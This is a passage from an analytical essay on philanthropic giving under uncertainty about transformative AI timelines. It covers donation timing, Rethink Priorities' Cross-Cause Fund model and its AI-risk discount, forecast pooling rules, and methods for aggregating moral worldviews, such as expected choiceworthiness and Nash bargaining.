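Funders must also decide when to spend. Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, gives a simple rule for donors who don't expect to learn more about where to give: they should invest if the return is higher than the rate at which doing good becomes more expensive.

Waiting is more attractive if a donor might learn of a better project in the meantime. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* illustrates this with invented numbers. A donor values $1 for her favourite project today as much as $1.70 for it in a year, so if she could fund only that project, she would need a return above 70% to wait. But if she might find something better, $1.40 that she can spend on anything next year could be worth as much to her as $1.70 tied to the project. A return above 40% would then be enough.

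TAI could greatly change both sides of this comparison. Rethink Priorities lists new funding opportunities and large investment returns among TAI's possible effects, and thinks these may be big enough for risk-neutral people to consider saving a decent part of their portfolio. It also lists effects that favour giving sooner. Today's values might become locked in before the donor has spent anything, and money would be worthless after an extinction. Progress in some critical areas might hit bottlenecks that more money may not clear. Saving is also risky because markets can crash, governments can expropriate the gains, and donors can lose interest. If many donors save, each later dollar may do less good.

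Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb is to give at least 2–8% in total over the entire period before TAI. A donor who expects TAI in ten years and gives 5% in total would average 0.5% a year. Giving 2–8% of her starting wealth every year would instead add up to 20–80% of it. Rethink Priorities doesn't say what the percentage is of, but its discussion of portfolios suggests it means the donor's wealth. It recommends starting low and giving more if AGI fails to arrive, but giving more now if the donor is concerned about AI safety or thinks TAI is unlikely in the next decade.

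So under this advice a longer timeline is a reason to give more today. Some donors instead treat a shorter timeline as a reason to give more now. Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, reports that his household gave away 81% of its 2025 income. According to the EA Forum Podcast version of the post, the couple had given half their income since 2014 and had now drawn on savings because they saw a critical window for preventing a disaster from powerful AI. This fits Rethink Priorities' exception for AI safety. The Kaufmans and Rethink Priorities both expect TAI fairly soon, but the Kaufmans' money has to take effect before it arrives, whereas the general advice is for donors whose money may do more good later.

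Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, two researchers at Forethought, argue for waiting even in much AI-related giving. In a 2026 podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discuss investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times, which they think markets haven't priced in. They also reject the idea that donors must spend everything before AGI. During the intelligence explosion, a foundation could pay for AI researchers to work on biodefence or on understanding AI systems, without the delay of hiring people. They suggest that donors who fear their own values will drift could give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that it might fail altogether if learning to give well takes years of real-world experience that AI labour can't shorten.

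According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft of the argument for saving proposed that large donors give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which distributes grants and so has an interest in early giving, thinks 30–50% is closer to the right figure. It imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. Other donors with AI shares would soon be ready to give $100 billion a year. If she waited until her money had grown tenfold, theirs would have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion would be 1% of the $1 trillion given that year.

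If a gift's effect is proportional to its share of the total, she has lost 98% of her impact. Under that severe assumption, each dollar does 500 times less good once total funding has grown 500-fold. Karnofsky's milder guess, that ten times as much money accomplishes about twice as much, implies that each dollar would do about 77 times less good. Even then, with ten times as many dollars, she would do only 13% as much good as with the original gift. Opportunities would have to become roughly eight times better for waiting to do as much good. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI labour to create such opportunities. They disagree with Manifund about this much more than about the date of TAI.

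Manifund also argues that a donor who waits for AI that can run her foundation may wait until people have lost their influence over events. It adds that new organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, so giving now creates organisations that donors can fund later. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks spending that prepares for much larger grants will often be the best use of money now. Manifund thinks most ordinary gifts already do that, so the two disagree less than the gap between 5% and 30–50% suggests.

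A donor can also spread gifts across the possible dates. Suppose she would divide her money equally between the years before TAI if she knew the date, and she thinks TAI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten. Averaging the two schedules gives 15% in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* applies a similar method to a full distribution with a median of seven years, and recommends giving about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The post leaves out investment returns, the main reason people give for waiting, and mentions them only as a possible extension. The gap between 20% in the first year and 2–8% in total therefore needn't come from different timelines.

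Values also affect when to give. One participant in the online discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* observed that saving makes much more sense for people who think the best futures are a narrow target and far more valuable than mere survival, because they may see better how to influence the future once the explosion has begun. Will's low figures in the table reflect this kind of view. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has more reason to spend before the explosion begins.

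For donors to global health, AI-driven extinction and abundance both seem to favour giving now, because nobody would need bednets later in either case. A reply in *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* describes a third possibility, in which AI displaces almost all human labour and leaves billions of people without work or savings, while those who already own capital become richer. A donor who had saved could then help far more people. The weight this possibility deserves depends on whether governments would share the new wealth, which is very uncertain.

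Most of these plans also assume the savings will grow. *Most donors get risk wrong* warns that much of the money effective altruists are counting on is in shares of a single company, Anthropic, and could change greatly in value within days. Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to do best on short timelines, because a longer wait leaves more time for a crash or for competitors to overtake them. A donor whose projects have the most leverage on long timelines could therefore end up rich only if timelines are short, when her money would matter least.

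### Widening the list of causes

The discussion so far takes the list of projects as given, but short timelines might also be a reason to change it. Häberli asked people in every cause to plan for TAI. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, goes further and proposes that effective altruism adopt the whole transition to a world with AGI as a mission. He would keep global health, animal welfare, AI safety and work on pandemics, and add problems such as the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups, preserving democracy, and governing space. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside the traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

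MacAskill's main reason is neglectedness. Technical AI safety now has training fellowships, prestige and, at some employers, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. Several of the other areas have almost no route in, which means they can't yet absorb many people. He expects most interested people to do something else for a while, as a few build the organisations the rest could join.

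The main objection is that if AI is very likely to take over, reducing that risk is essentially all that matters. MacAskill replies that several people he has spoken to put the risk much higher than he does and still think the other areas are important. This is only mild support, because he doesn't give their estimates or their reasons.

Forethought's formula allows a better test. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 times the value of a future without takeover. Raising that value by 0.01, on a scale where a near-best future counts as 1, adds 0.01 times the chance of avoiding takeover. The second gain is larger whenever the chance of avoiding takeover exceeds the value of a future without it. With Mia's medium-timeline figure of 0.27, this holds if takeover risk is below 73%. With Will's 0.068, it holds if the risk is below about 93%.

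The objection therefore succeeds for people who think takeover is nearly certain, but at more moderate levels of risk it fails if the two kinds of gain are equally easy to achieve. They may not be, because safety researchers at least have organisations and methods to work with, while nobody has shown how to raise the value of the whole future by a hundredth. The answer can also vary with worldview even if the probability of takeover does not, because how good the future would be without takeover is partly a moral question.

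A second objection is that much of this work is useful only if TAI is some way off. MacAskill concedes that it achieves less if TAI is three years away, but like Forethought he doubts that such short timelines have the highest leverage. In his example, a typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would start in 2028, too late for the shortest timelines. Problems such as the rights of AI systems would still need people to work on them then.

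He also thinks people are wrong to treat "AI" as one cause among several, because it is a set of predictions with consequences for almost anything they might care about. One commenter on the essay, Nick Laing, liked the proposal but warned against hurrying people out of fields where they have spent years building skills and influence, since large organisations often take decades to grow. MacAskill replied that the next two decades will more likely than not bring more change than the last two centuries, and that it would be surprising if the right priorities stayed the same throughout. He plans to keep his own focus for the next five years and then reassess, partly because he sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive within ten years.

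## Where to put the timeline in a cross-cause model

To act on any of this, a funder has to turn it into numbers, and the structure of the model limits what those numbers can represent. Rethink Priorities has published two versions of a model that divides the money in its Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched on 20 May 2026 for donors who want to do the most good regardless of cause. The two versions treat AI quite differently, but neither has an input for the date of TAI, so a timeline can affect the results only through other inputs.

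The Cross-Cause Fund passes donations to eight specialist funds. GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) work on global health. Three funds help animals, mostly farmed ones. Sentinel Bio works on biological catastrophes, and Longview Philanthropy runs one fund for nuclear weapons policy and another for AI safety. Donors who disagree with Rethink Priorities' assumptions can enter their own in Donor Compass, a free tool that runs the same model and has both a short quiz and an advanced mode that shows every input.

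### The May 2026 model

The model starts from estimates of what each fund achieves with additional money. Each estimate is a grid with six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight risk profiles, from plain expected value to heavy extra weight on avoiding harm. The grids contain no moral weights, so a user can change moral views without rebuilding the grids.

In May the model scored these grids under 14 worldviews. Each had its own moral weights, risk profile, "AI-risk discount" and factor between 0 and 1 for each time period. Five of the 14, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away, on the grounds that nobody can predict effects so distant. The model then combined the worldviews using nine aggregation methods and averaged the results. It allocated an assumed budget of $200 million in $2 million steps,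 lowering each fund's score as it received money.

Beliefs about AI entered the model through the AI-risk discount. If a worldview included a 40% weight on a near-term AI catastrophe, the model cut that worldview's scores for every fund except the AI safety fund by 40%. Each worldview therefore contained a forecast as well as moral weights. In practice, the forecast may not have varied between worldviews. When a commenter asked about the discount, Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities described a blanket 40% cut and mentioned no differences between worldviews.

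### What the 40% stood for

Davis reached the figure by informally asking several people who work on cause prioritisation or AI, including some at AI companies, and combining their answers with his own judgement. He called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it. He hoped to improve it with a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's. Such a panel should include people from outside AI, since those who expect TAI soon are more likely to have gone into the field.

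A better survey would still need a clear definition of the number. The launch announcement defined it by the weight on a near-term AI catastrophe, while Davis said it also covered the chance that AI makes other work less useful or pointless. Many different forecasts could produce the same 40%. The lives-saved line for GiveWell has 90% of its benefits in the first five years, so even if TAI were certain to wipe out every benefit after that, it would also have to wipe out a third of the earlier ones to bring the total loss to 40%.

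Someone who counts life-years when people live them, and who thinks TAI could affect these children only by causing extinction, could reach a 40% discount more easily. They would need to put the chance that TAI causes extinction at 46% on the short timeline from the earlier example, or 86% on the long one. Two donors could therefore enter the same discount while disagreeing about both the date of TAI and its dangers, and the model would not show that disagreement.

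The Donor Compass quiz made this harder to notice. Its question was "How much priority should reducing existential risk from AI receive over other causes?", answered on a slider from 0% to 100%. One user commented on Rethink Priorities' announcement that the question had confused them and a colleague. The user could not tell what 20% or 50% meant, and thought the model should already account for AI's effects. The question is worded as one about priority, but the answer should be a forecast of how much value other projects will lose. A donor who considers AI safety supremely important but expects bednets to work as well as ever therefore has no sensible answer to give.

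### Why a 90% discount moved so little money

Davis told the donor who had questioned the animal funds' share, then 46%, that a higher discount would not substantially change it. Raising the discount from 40% to 90% also gave little more to AI safety, and it reduced the total for catastrophic risks. He attributed this to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and the way the model combines worldviews.

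This is partly because multiplying several scores by the same factor can't change their order. If cage-free campaigns score twice as high as bednets under a worldview, they still do after a 90% cut to both. The discount changes only how AI safety compares with everything else, so it changes where money goes only if the AI fund is close enough behind the leader for the cut to close the gap.

Scores from Rethink Priorities' walkthrough show how wide the gap can be. Each unit is worth one human life-year. The scores are for an illustrative worldview that values only humans and gives some weight to the far future, with the AI-risk discount set to zero. They come from a dataset dated 31 March 2026, and they illustrate the mechanism but are not the fund's live inputs.

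| Fund | Risk-neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| LEAF | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The risk-neutral scores for the catastrophic risk funds are enormous because they include all the future generations who would never live if humanity died out. Biosecurity scores about ten times as high as AI safety. After a 40% cut it still scores six times as high. AI safety takes the lead only when the discount passes

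1 − (1.10 × 10³⁰) ÷ (1.12 × 10³¹) ≈ 90.2%.

At exactly 90%, biosecurity is still just ahead, with a score of 1.12 × 10³⁰. The AI fund could start to receive money around that point if the budget were large enough, because biosecurity's score falls as it receives funding.

The upside-sceptical profile gives full weight to a fund's simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then rapidly less, reaching zero by the 99.9th. Nearly all the expected value of the catastrophic risk funds comes from those top outcomes. Without them, the outcomes in which the funds' work does harm outweigh the rest, and all three scores turn negative, with AI safety's by far the lowest. No discount on the other funds can then move AI safety ahead of them. A 90% cut leaves GiveWell with 1,980, and even a 100% cut leaves it with zero, still above AI safety's negative score.

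The result for a whole portfolio depends on how much money is allocated to each kind of worldview. One of the walkthrough's examples divides $100 million among worldviews by credence. The $45 million for a risk-neutral worldview focused on humanity's long-term future goes to biosecurity and nuclear work. The other $55 million is for two upside-sceptical worldviews, with $40 million going to animal funds and $15 million to GiveWell. A discount above 90% in every worldview could move some of the $45 million to AI safety, but it would not change how the $55 million is spent.

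Davis thought the total for catastrophic risks fell at a 90% discount probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't be the whole explanation if he raised the discount equally in every worldview, because the same discount applied to the animal and health funds, so biosecurity kept its place relative to them within each worldview. The fall must then have come from how the worldviews interact when the model combines them.

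The 90% test couldn't show whether a timeline would reorder bednets, cage-free campaigns and biosecurity, because the factor it varied could not change their order. Its result is therefore not evidence that timelines hardly matter. The discount also doesn't depend on when benefits arrive, so it would apply equally to the GiveWell line and the invented nursing reform, although early TAI could remove far more of the reform's value.

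The discount also left out the effect of a timeline on AI safety work itself. The AI fund's score was the same whether TAI was two years away or twenty, although how much the fund could achieve might be very different. A user who expected TAI next year could only make AI safety look better relative to other causes, even if she thought it was too late for new grants to achieve anything.

### A multiplier for each fund

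Rethink Priorities has since changed the design, and its methodology page now describes a separate AI multiplier for each fund. The multiplier can be above 1, for example if AI speeds up the research the fund pays for. It will be below 1 if AI undermines the fund's plans, or if the same good would increasingly happen without the fund. Extinction risk now has its own part of the model.

The multipliers are also the same for every worldview. The FAQ groups the effects of TAI with cost-effectiveness and diminishing returns as inputs that are ["fixed and worldview-independent"]. Worldviews supply moral weights, attitudes to risk and the degree of doubt about far-future effects. This is close to using a shared timeline, which the distinction between forecasts and values supports.

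Neither page gives a date or a reason for the change, and both refer readers to a separate log of updates. The new multipliers allow biosecurity and nuclear work to be treated separately, as Davis had suggested in May, but that may not be why the model changed. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, a post about the first distribution of more than $700,000, still describes a discount that depends on the worldview. Anyone who quotes one of the fund's allocations should check which version of the model produced it.

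Moving extinction to its own part of the model removes one ambiguity but makes it possible to count extinction risk twice. Suppose a donor expects a 20% chance that extinction cuts off a fund's benefits, and expects AI to halve them otherwise. The fund should keep 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its value. She should enter 0.5 as the multiplier, because the model applies the extinction risk separately. If she enters 0.4, the model will apply that risk again and leave the fund with 32%.

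A similar overlap can arise with the new "wash-out" factors. Each worldview now sets one for each time period, to allow for the chance that a fund's effects fade or that the future is smaller than the model assumes. These are beliefs about facts, so Rethink Priorities still lets some factual inputs vary by worldview. If a worldview expects health gains to fade after 2040 because AI will have transformed medicine, and the health fund's multiplier already allows for that, the model counts the same forecast twice. The wash-out factor also, in effect, reintroduces a worldview-specific timeline. The simplest remedy is a written rule that wash-out factors exclude the effects of AI.

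The multiplier also gives the same value to two different prospects. Suppose a project would save ten lives if AI changed nothing. If there is a 40% chance that AI makes it useless, it saves six lives in expectation. If AI is certain to make it 40% less effective, it saves six lives for sure. A risk-neutral donor has no reason to prefer either, but a donor who especially dislikes achieving nothing should prefer the certain six. Davis suspected in May that separating these two cases, and specifying when the effects in each cause occur, would be a bigger improvement than making the discount more precise.

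The later model makes this kind of separation for animals. It records the probability that a chicken's welfare matters at all separately from how much it matters if it does, so helping chickens can count as a gamble under cautious worldviews. The AI multiplier isn't split this way, but a modeller could give each fund a probability that AI wipes out its impact and a separate multiplier for the case in which it doesn't.

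### Sharing the timeline and calculating the multiplier

Using the same multipliers for every worldview goes slightly too far, because the right multiplier can depend on moral weights even when everyone agrees about AI. In the walkthrough, saving lives contributes 12,895 of GiveWell's 20,024 points, and the other 7,129 come from less disability and higher incomes. If everyone expects AI to remove 5% of the benefit from saving lives and half of the other benefits, GiveWell's multiplier should be 79% under the walkthrough's worldview and 95% under one that gives weight only to saving lives.

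The same thing happens with time. The nursing reform had a multiplier of 0.17 under the short timeline with no benefits surviving TAI. If everything after 20 years is ignored, the reform's benefits total only 8,000 life-years, of which 2,000 remain under that timeline, so the multiplier is 0.25. A modeller who still used 0.17 would undervalue the reform by almost a third. The error could be much larger for biosecurity, where worldviews can differ on whether to count only deaths in the next few decades or all future generations.

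The modeller can avoid these errors by sharing the forecast and letting the model work out the multiplier within each worldview. The walkthrough's scoring formula needs only one extra term:

score = Σₑ w(e) × Σₜ b(e, t) × d(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × m(e)].

Here *e* is an effect, such as lives saved or income doubled, and *b*, *S* and *m* are defined as before, except that *b* and *m* now have separate values for each effect. The worldview supplies the moral weight *w(e)* of each effect and the weight *d(t)* of each period. *S(t)* and *m(e)* are the same for everyone. When a forecast changes, the modeller only has to change *S(t)* once to update every score.

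The formula suits health and animal projects better than work on extinction risk. Whether TAI arrives in 2030 or 2050, almost all benefits more than 500 years away will come after it, so *S(t)* is close to zero for them. The biosecurity fund's impact depends more on whether it can prevent a catastrophe before TAI changes the danger, and on whether humanity survives AI afterwards. The AI fund's impact depends on its leverage, which the modeller has to estimate for each possible arrival period. The modeller has to include these factors when estimating the funds' impact, before scoring that impact under any worldview.

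### Comparing the designs

The table shows how many inputs each design needs for eight funds, 14 worldviews and six time periods, excluding extinction. Rethink Priorities has used the first two designs.

| Design | Inputs about AI | What it can express | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount per worldview, on all non-AI funds | 14 | Worldviews that disagree about AI | The date of TAI and every difference between non-AI funds |
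| One multiplier per fund, for all worldviews | 8 | Funds that gain or lose by different amounts | The date of TAI, and which benefits it affects |
| One multiplier per fund in each worldview | 112 | Almost any disagreement | Whether worldviews differ over facts or over values |
| Shared timeline, with one survival share per fund | 14 | How news about TAI changes each fund | Differences between the effects of a single fund |
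| One timeline per worldview, with one survival share per fund | 92 | Worldviews with their own forecasts | Moral views paired with forecasts that no listed worldview holds |

Eight multipliers are the easiest to explain and collect, and they are a reasonable choice if the modeller records the timeline behind them. Without that record, nobody will know how to revise them. If GiveWell's multiplier were 0.75 and a new report moved the median date for TAI from 2032 to 2029, whoever updated the model couldn't tell whether 0.75 was based on an early date or on a late one with severe effects.

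The shared timeline needs only six more numbers than this, and its parts are easier to check. A forecaster can assess the chance of TAI within ten years, and a malaria specialist can estimate how much of a programme would survive it, without either needing the other's expertise. Few people could defend a single number that combines the two. The drawback is that the survival shares are mostly guesswork, as the cage-free example showed, and separating them from the timeline does not make them reliable.

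It seems unlikely that anyone could fill in 112 multipliers carefully. Whoever tried would probably copy most of them from one worldview to the next, without recording why the few others differed. Giving each worldview its own timeline is more manageable, because the modeller can at least ask for the evidence behind each timeline.

### Tests to run

Modellers can test how much the choice matters by changing one set of inputs at a time. Rethink Priorities says that beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and doubts about predicting the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness in deciding where money should go. It is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis, and the 90% test cannot replace varying a timeline.

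To test the timeline alone, the modeller should replace the shared distribution with a plausible early one and then a plausible late one, keeping the moral weights, credences, attitudes to risk and aggregation methods fixed. Each run needs new multipliers for every fund and may also need new estimates of how much extinction risk comes from AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in these shares can move significant parts of the allocation. On the home page of its *Cross-Cause Fund*, it expresses less confidence in the split between the catastrophic risk funds than in the rest of the allocation.

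The modeller should then restore the original timeline and vary only the moral weights, recording in both tests how many dollars move between funds. As a rough guide, in the walkthrough's $100 million example, setting the value of animals to zero would move the $40 million in the animal funds, most likely to global health. A 40% discount on every non-AI fund would probably move no money, because biosecurity and nuclear work would still score about six times as high as AI safety.

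That comparison is biased against the timeline because it sets an extreme moral view against a blunt discount. The two tests should use changes that are about equally plausible, such as moving each input to values that the funder thinks have a one-in-ten chance of being too high or too low. Even then, moral weights may well have the wider range. One commenter noted that the lowest option above zero in the Donor Compass quiz puts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's, whereas counting neurons would put it at about a millionth, a thousand times lower. If a shrimp project scores 100 times as high as bednets with the quiz's weight, it scores a tenth as high with the neuron count. By comparison, moving from the long timeline to the short one changes the nursing reform's value by a factor of about four, and the GiveWell line's by much less.

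The timeline can still determine choices that moral weights can't. Bednets and the nursing reform both produce years of human life, so changing the value of a life-year changes their value by the same proportion. The date of TAI, however, can make one worth four times as much as the other. The modeller should therefore check the rankings within each cause as well as the totals between causes, because a different timeline could shift most of the health budget from one intervention to another without changing its size.

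The tests also need to vary some inputs together, because a modeller who assumes that benefits survive TAI intact, and never varies the share that survives, could wrongly conclude that the date of TAI is irrelevant. Rethink Priorities (2023) found with an earlier model that much of a project's expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. Changing one input at a time from its central value would miss many of these combinations. Running an early timeline with low survival shares, and again with high ones, would catch the most important ones here.

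The funder can test how much the choice between shared and worldview-specific timelines matters by running the model twice, once with each worldview's own forecast and once with the average of those forecasts, weighted by how credible the funder finds each. If the two runs allocate only $2 million of the $200 million differently, the funder can use the shared timeline and research other questions. If they allocate $40 million differently, it should find out which forecast causes the difference and examine the evidence for it before making any grants.

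## How to combine worldviews that disagree about timelines

Better evidence won't always settle which forecast is right, and funders still have to make grants. A funder can pool the forecasts into one timeline before applying anyone's values, or let each worldview keep its own forecast and combine the recommendations. The two methods can produce very different allocations from the same inputs.

### Pooling the forecasts first

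The plain average of a 60% and a 10% forecast for TAI by 2032 is 35%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.111. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.408, which corresponds to a probability of 0.408 ÷ 1.408 ≈ 29%.

The best argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether people update their forecasts on new evidence before or after pooling them. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online post on pooling rules, describes this property, which is called external Bayesianity. For example, news that is three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't would raise the forecasts of 60% and 10% to 82% and 25%. The geometric mean of their odds would then give 55%, as would updating the pooled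 29%. With the plain average, the funder would get 53% if the teams update first and 62% if it updates the pooled 35%.

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) explains why a group whose members share values but hold different opinions should care about this. It extends the "Dutch book" argument, which shows that someone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. A funder that plans to go from 35% to 53% on news that should take it to 62% could accept such a series of bets.

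But if the two forecasts come from rival methods and the funder is unsure which to trust, the news should also change how much it trusts each one. As in the earlier example about trend extrapolation, the weight on the higher forecast rises from 50% to about 65%, and the new weighted average is 62%, as Bayes' rule requires. The problem arises only if the funder returns to equal weights every time, perhaps because it has promised its teams an equal say.

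The plain average also works better for a whole distribution of dates. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to TAI by 2032, 35% to TAI between then and 2050, and 5% to later or never, while another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. The plain average for 2032 is 35% however the funder divides up the later dates. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three periods and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 39% for TAI by 2032, but the same method gives 29% if the funder uses only two periods, before and after 2032. The funder can avoid this inconsistency by pooling the odds separately for each cut-off date. But then, whenever the evidence bears differently on 2040 and 2060, updating the forecasts before pooling them no longer gives the same result as updating afterwards.

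Extreme forecasts also have far more influence on the geometric mean of odds than on the plain average. If the lower forecast were 0.1% instead of 10%, the plain average would be 30% and the geometric mean of odds would be about 4%. That much influence is appropriate if the forecaster has very strong evidence, but not if she is overconfident.

Neither rule can account for evidence that the teams haven't shared. Suppose both teams start at 20%, and each then learns a different, independent fact that is 2.5 times as likely if TAI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't. Each team is now at 38%, so either rule gives 38%, but someone who knew both facts would be at 61%. Some forecasters allow for unshared evidence by "extremising", which means raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. *Aggregating forecasts* reports an estimate that the best power for one set of data was between 1.161 and 3.921. Applied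 to the pooled 29%, powers in that range give forecasts from 26% down to 3%. For the two teams at 38%, extremising would move the forecast in the wrong direction, because it makes any probability under 50% smaller. The teams should exchange their evidence first, then use the pooling rule for any disagreement that remains.

The choice of rule hardly matters for many decisions. The slow project from the earlier example is worth 130 at 35% and 142 at 29%, so it beats the fast project's 100 either way. A plain average with weights that are updated on evidence seems the better default for two rival methods, partly because it is easier to explain to a board.

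### Leaving the disagreement in

A funder that doesn't pool needs an aggregation method to turn several worldviews' scores into one allocation. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an upside-sceptical worldview has 80% of the credence and a risk-neutral one has 20%. Splitting $10 million by credence sends $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) gives biosecurity the whole $10 million. "Choiceworthiness" is how strongly a moral view favours an option. The funder multiplies each worldview's score for a fund by its credence in that worldview, adds up the results, and backs the fund with the highest total. GiveWell's total is about 20,000. Biosecurity's is

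0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) − 0.8 × (5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰.

Rethink Priorities comments that the 80% credence on the sceptical side makes no practical difference. A slightly higher credence would make one. Once credence in the risk-neutral worldview falls below about 4.4%, biosecurity's total turns negative, so a drop from 5% to 4% would move the entire budget from biosecurity to GiveWell.

Under a credence split, a worldview's timeline affects only how that worldview's share is spent. GiveWell scores about 16% more than LEAF, the lead exposure fund, under the sceptical worldview. A timeline that cut GiveWell's score by 15% and left LEAF's unchanged would move that worldview's whole $8 million to LEAF, but would not affect the $2 million for biosecurity. Each forecast influences the budget in proportion to the credence in the moral views attached to it, however good the forecast is.

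MEC distorts the forecasts more seriously. Suppose the funder has equal credence in two worldviews that value the same fast and slow projects. The first counts every benefit 100 times as heavily as the second and comes with the 60% forecast, while the second comes with the 10% forecast. The fast project scores 10,000 under the first worldview and 100 under the second, an average of 5,050. The slow project scores 8,000 and 180, an average of 4,090. The funder therefore chooses the fast project, as if it put the probability of TAI by 2032 at 59.5%. That figure is close to 60% because the first worldview has larger moral weights, which are not evidence about AI. The funder finds the two forecasts equally credible, so averaging them gives 35%, and at that probability the slow project is better under both worldviews.

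MEC also needs a common scale for different moral views. Its defenders say that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, whereas two moral theories may share no unit. The choice of unit can decide the result. For example, a funder might think it equally likely that a hen's year is worth a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of a person's year. If it averages these values while holding the value of a person's year fixed, a person's year is worth about 198 hen-years. If it holds the value of a hen's year fixed instead, the average is 5,050 hen-years.

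Averaging over dates within each moral view avoids this problem, because a year of healthy life has the same value under any one moral view whether TAI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

### Bargaining

Kaczmarek and colleagues want to keep the appeal of a proportional split without its waste. They imagine a representative for each moral theory, who owns a share of the money equal to the credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares alone or make deals. The authors use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

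(value of the deal to the first − value of no deal to the first) × (value of the deal to the second − value of no deal to the second).

In their example, a donor gives equal weight to a view that favours more births and a view that favours fewer. If each view's representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the effects cancel out and neither side gains anything. Both sides also see some good in malaria nets, and spending all the money on nets would be worth 3 to each. The product of their gains would then be 3 × 3 = 9, and no other use of the money gives a higher product. The rule also favours even gains. It ranks a deal that gives each side 4 above one that gives them 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12.

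Multiplying one side's values by a billion multiplies every product by a billion and leaves the best deal unchanged, so scores as large as 10³¹ give a side no advantage. In the 80/20 case, the sceptical side would like to stop the biosecurity grants because it expects them to do harm on average, but it has nothing of value to offer the risk-neutral side in return. The allocation therefore stays at $8 million and $2 million if the credence split is the starting point.

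The main weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on how much the parties bargain over at once. Two teams that negotiate only one year's grants can't agree that one will spend more this year and the other next year. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this the problem of small worlds. The result also depends on what happens if talks fail.

Some funders would rather not choose a single method. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* also describes My Favourite Theory, which follows the most credible worldview alone and would give GiveWell the full $10 million. A funder that trusted this method, the credence split and MEC equally could average the three allocations and give GiveWell $6 million and biosecurity $4 million. Rethink Priorities now does something similar with six methods, each with its own credence, and advises against giving any of them more than half. Its *We should be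 more uncertain about cause prioritization* supports this caution, arguing that the methods disagree profoundly even when they start from the same beliefs and facts. Averaging limits the damage from a bad method, but if each worldview has its own timeline, each method weights the forecasts differently, and nobody can tell what date for TAI the final portfolio assumes.

### When agreement misleads

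Bargainers accept a deal when each side expects to gain. If they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, both can expect to gain from a deal that is bad for both.

Say an AI team and a health team each put 12 units of their budgets into a pot. The organiser takes 2 units in fees. In 2032, the remaining 22 go to the AI team if TAI has arrived and to the health team if it hasn't. The AI team thinks TAI has an 80% chance of arriving by then, and the health team thinks 20%.

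| Team | Gain if TAI comes by 2032 | Gain if it doesn't | Team's own forecast | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | +10 | −12 | 80% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Health | −12 | +10 | 20% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |

Both teams approve, but they can't both gain on average. The AI team gains only if the probability of TAI by 2032 is above about 55%, and the health team only if it is below about 45%. At 50%, each team loses one unit on average, and a funder that owns both budgets has paid 2 units to move money between them.

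Real proposals are less obviously bets. Two teams might fund an institute that will work on AI safety if TAI looks close and on public health if it doesn't, even though it will do each job a little worse than a specialist would. Each team could vote for the institute because it expects the institute to end up working on the cause that team prefers.

Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin objects that people may prefer the same option for incompatible reasons, and that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to follow it, even though each person's reasoning can be sound. The economist Qu recounts the example of a duel, which both parties enter because each expects to benefit at the other's expense. *Robust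 Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a rule requiring a two-thirds majority because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

### What the theorems say

A group of results in economics shows how general the problem is. They start from these assumptions:

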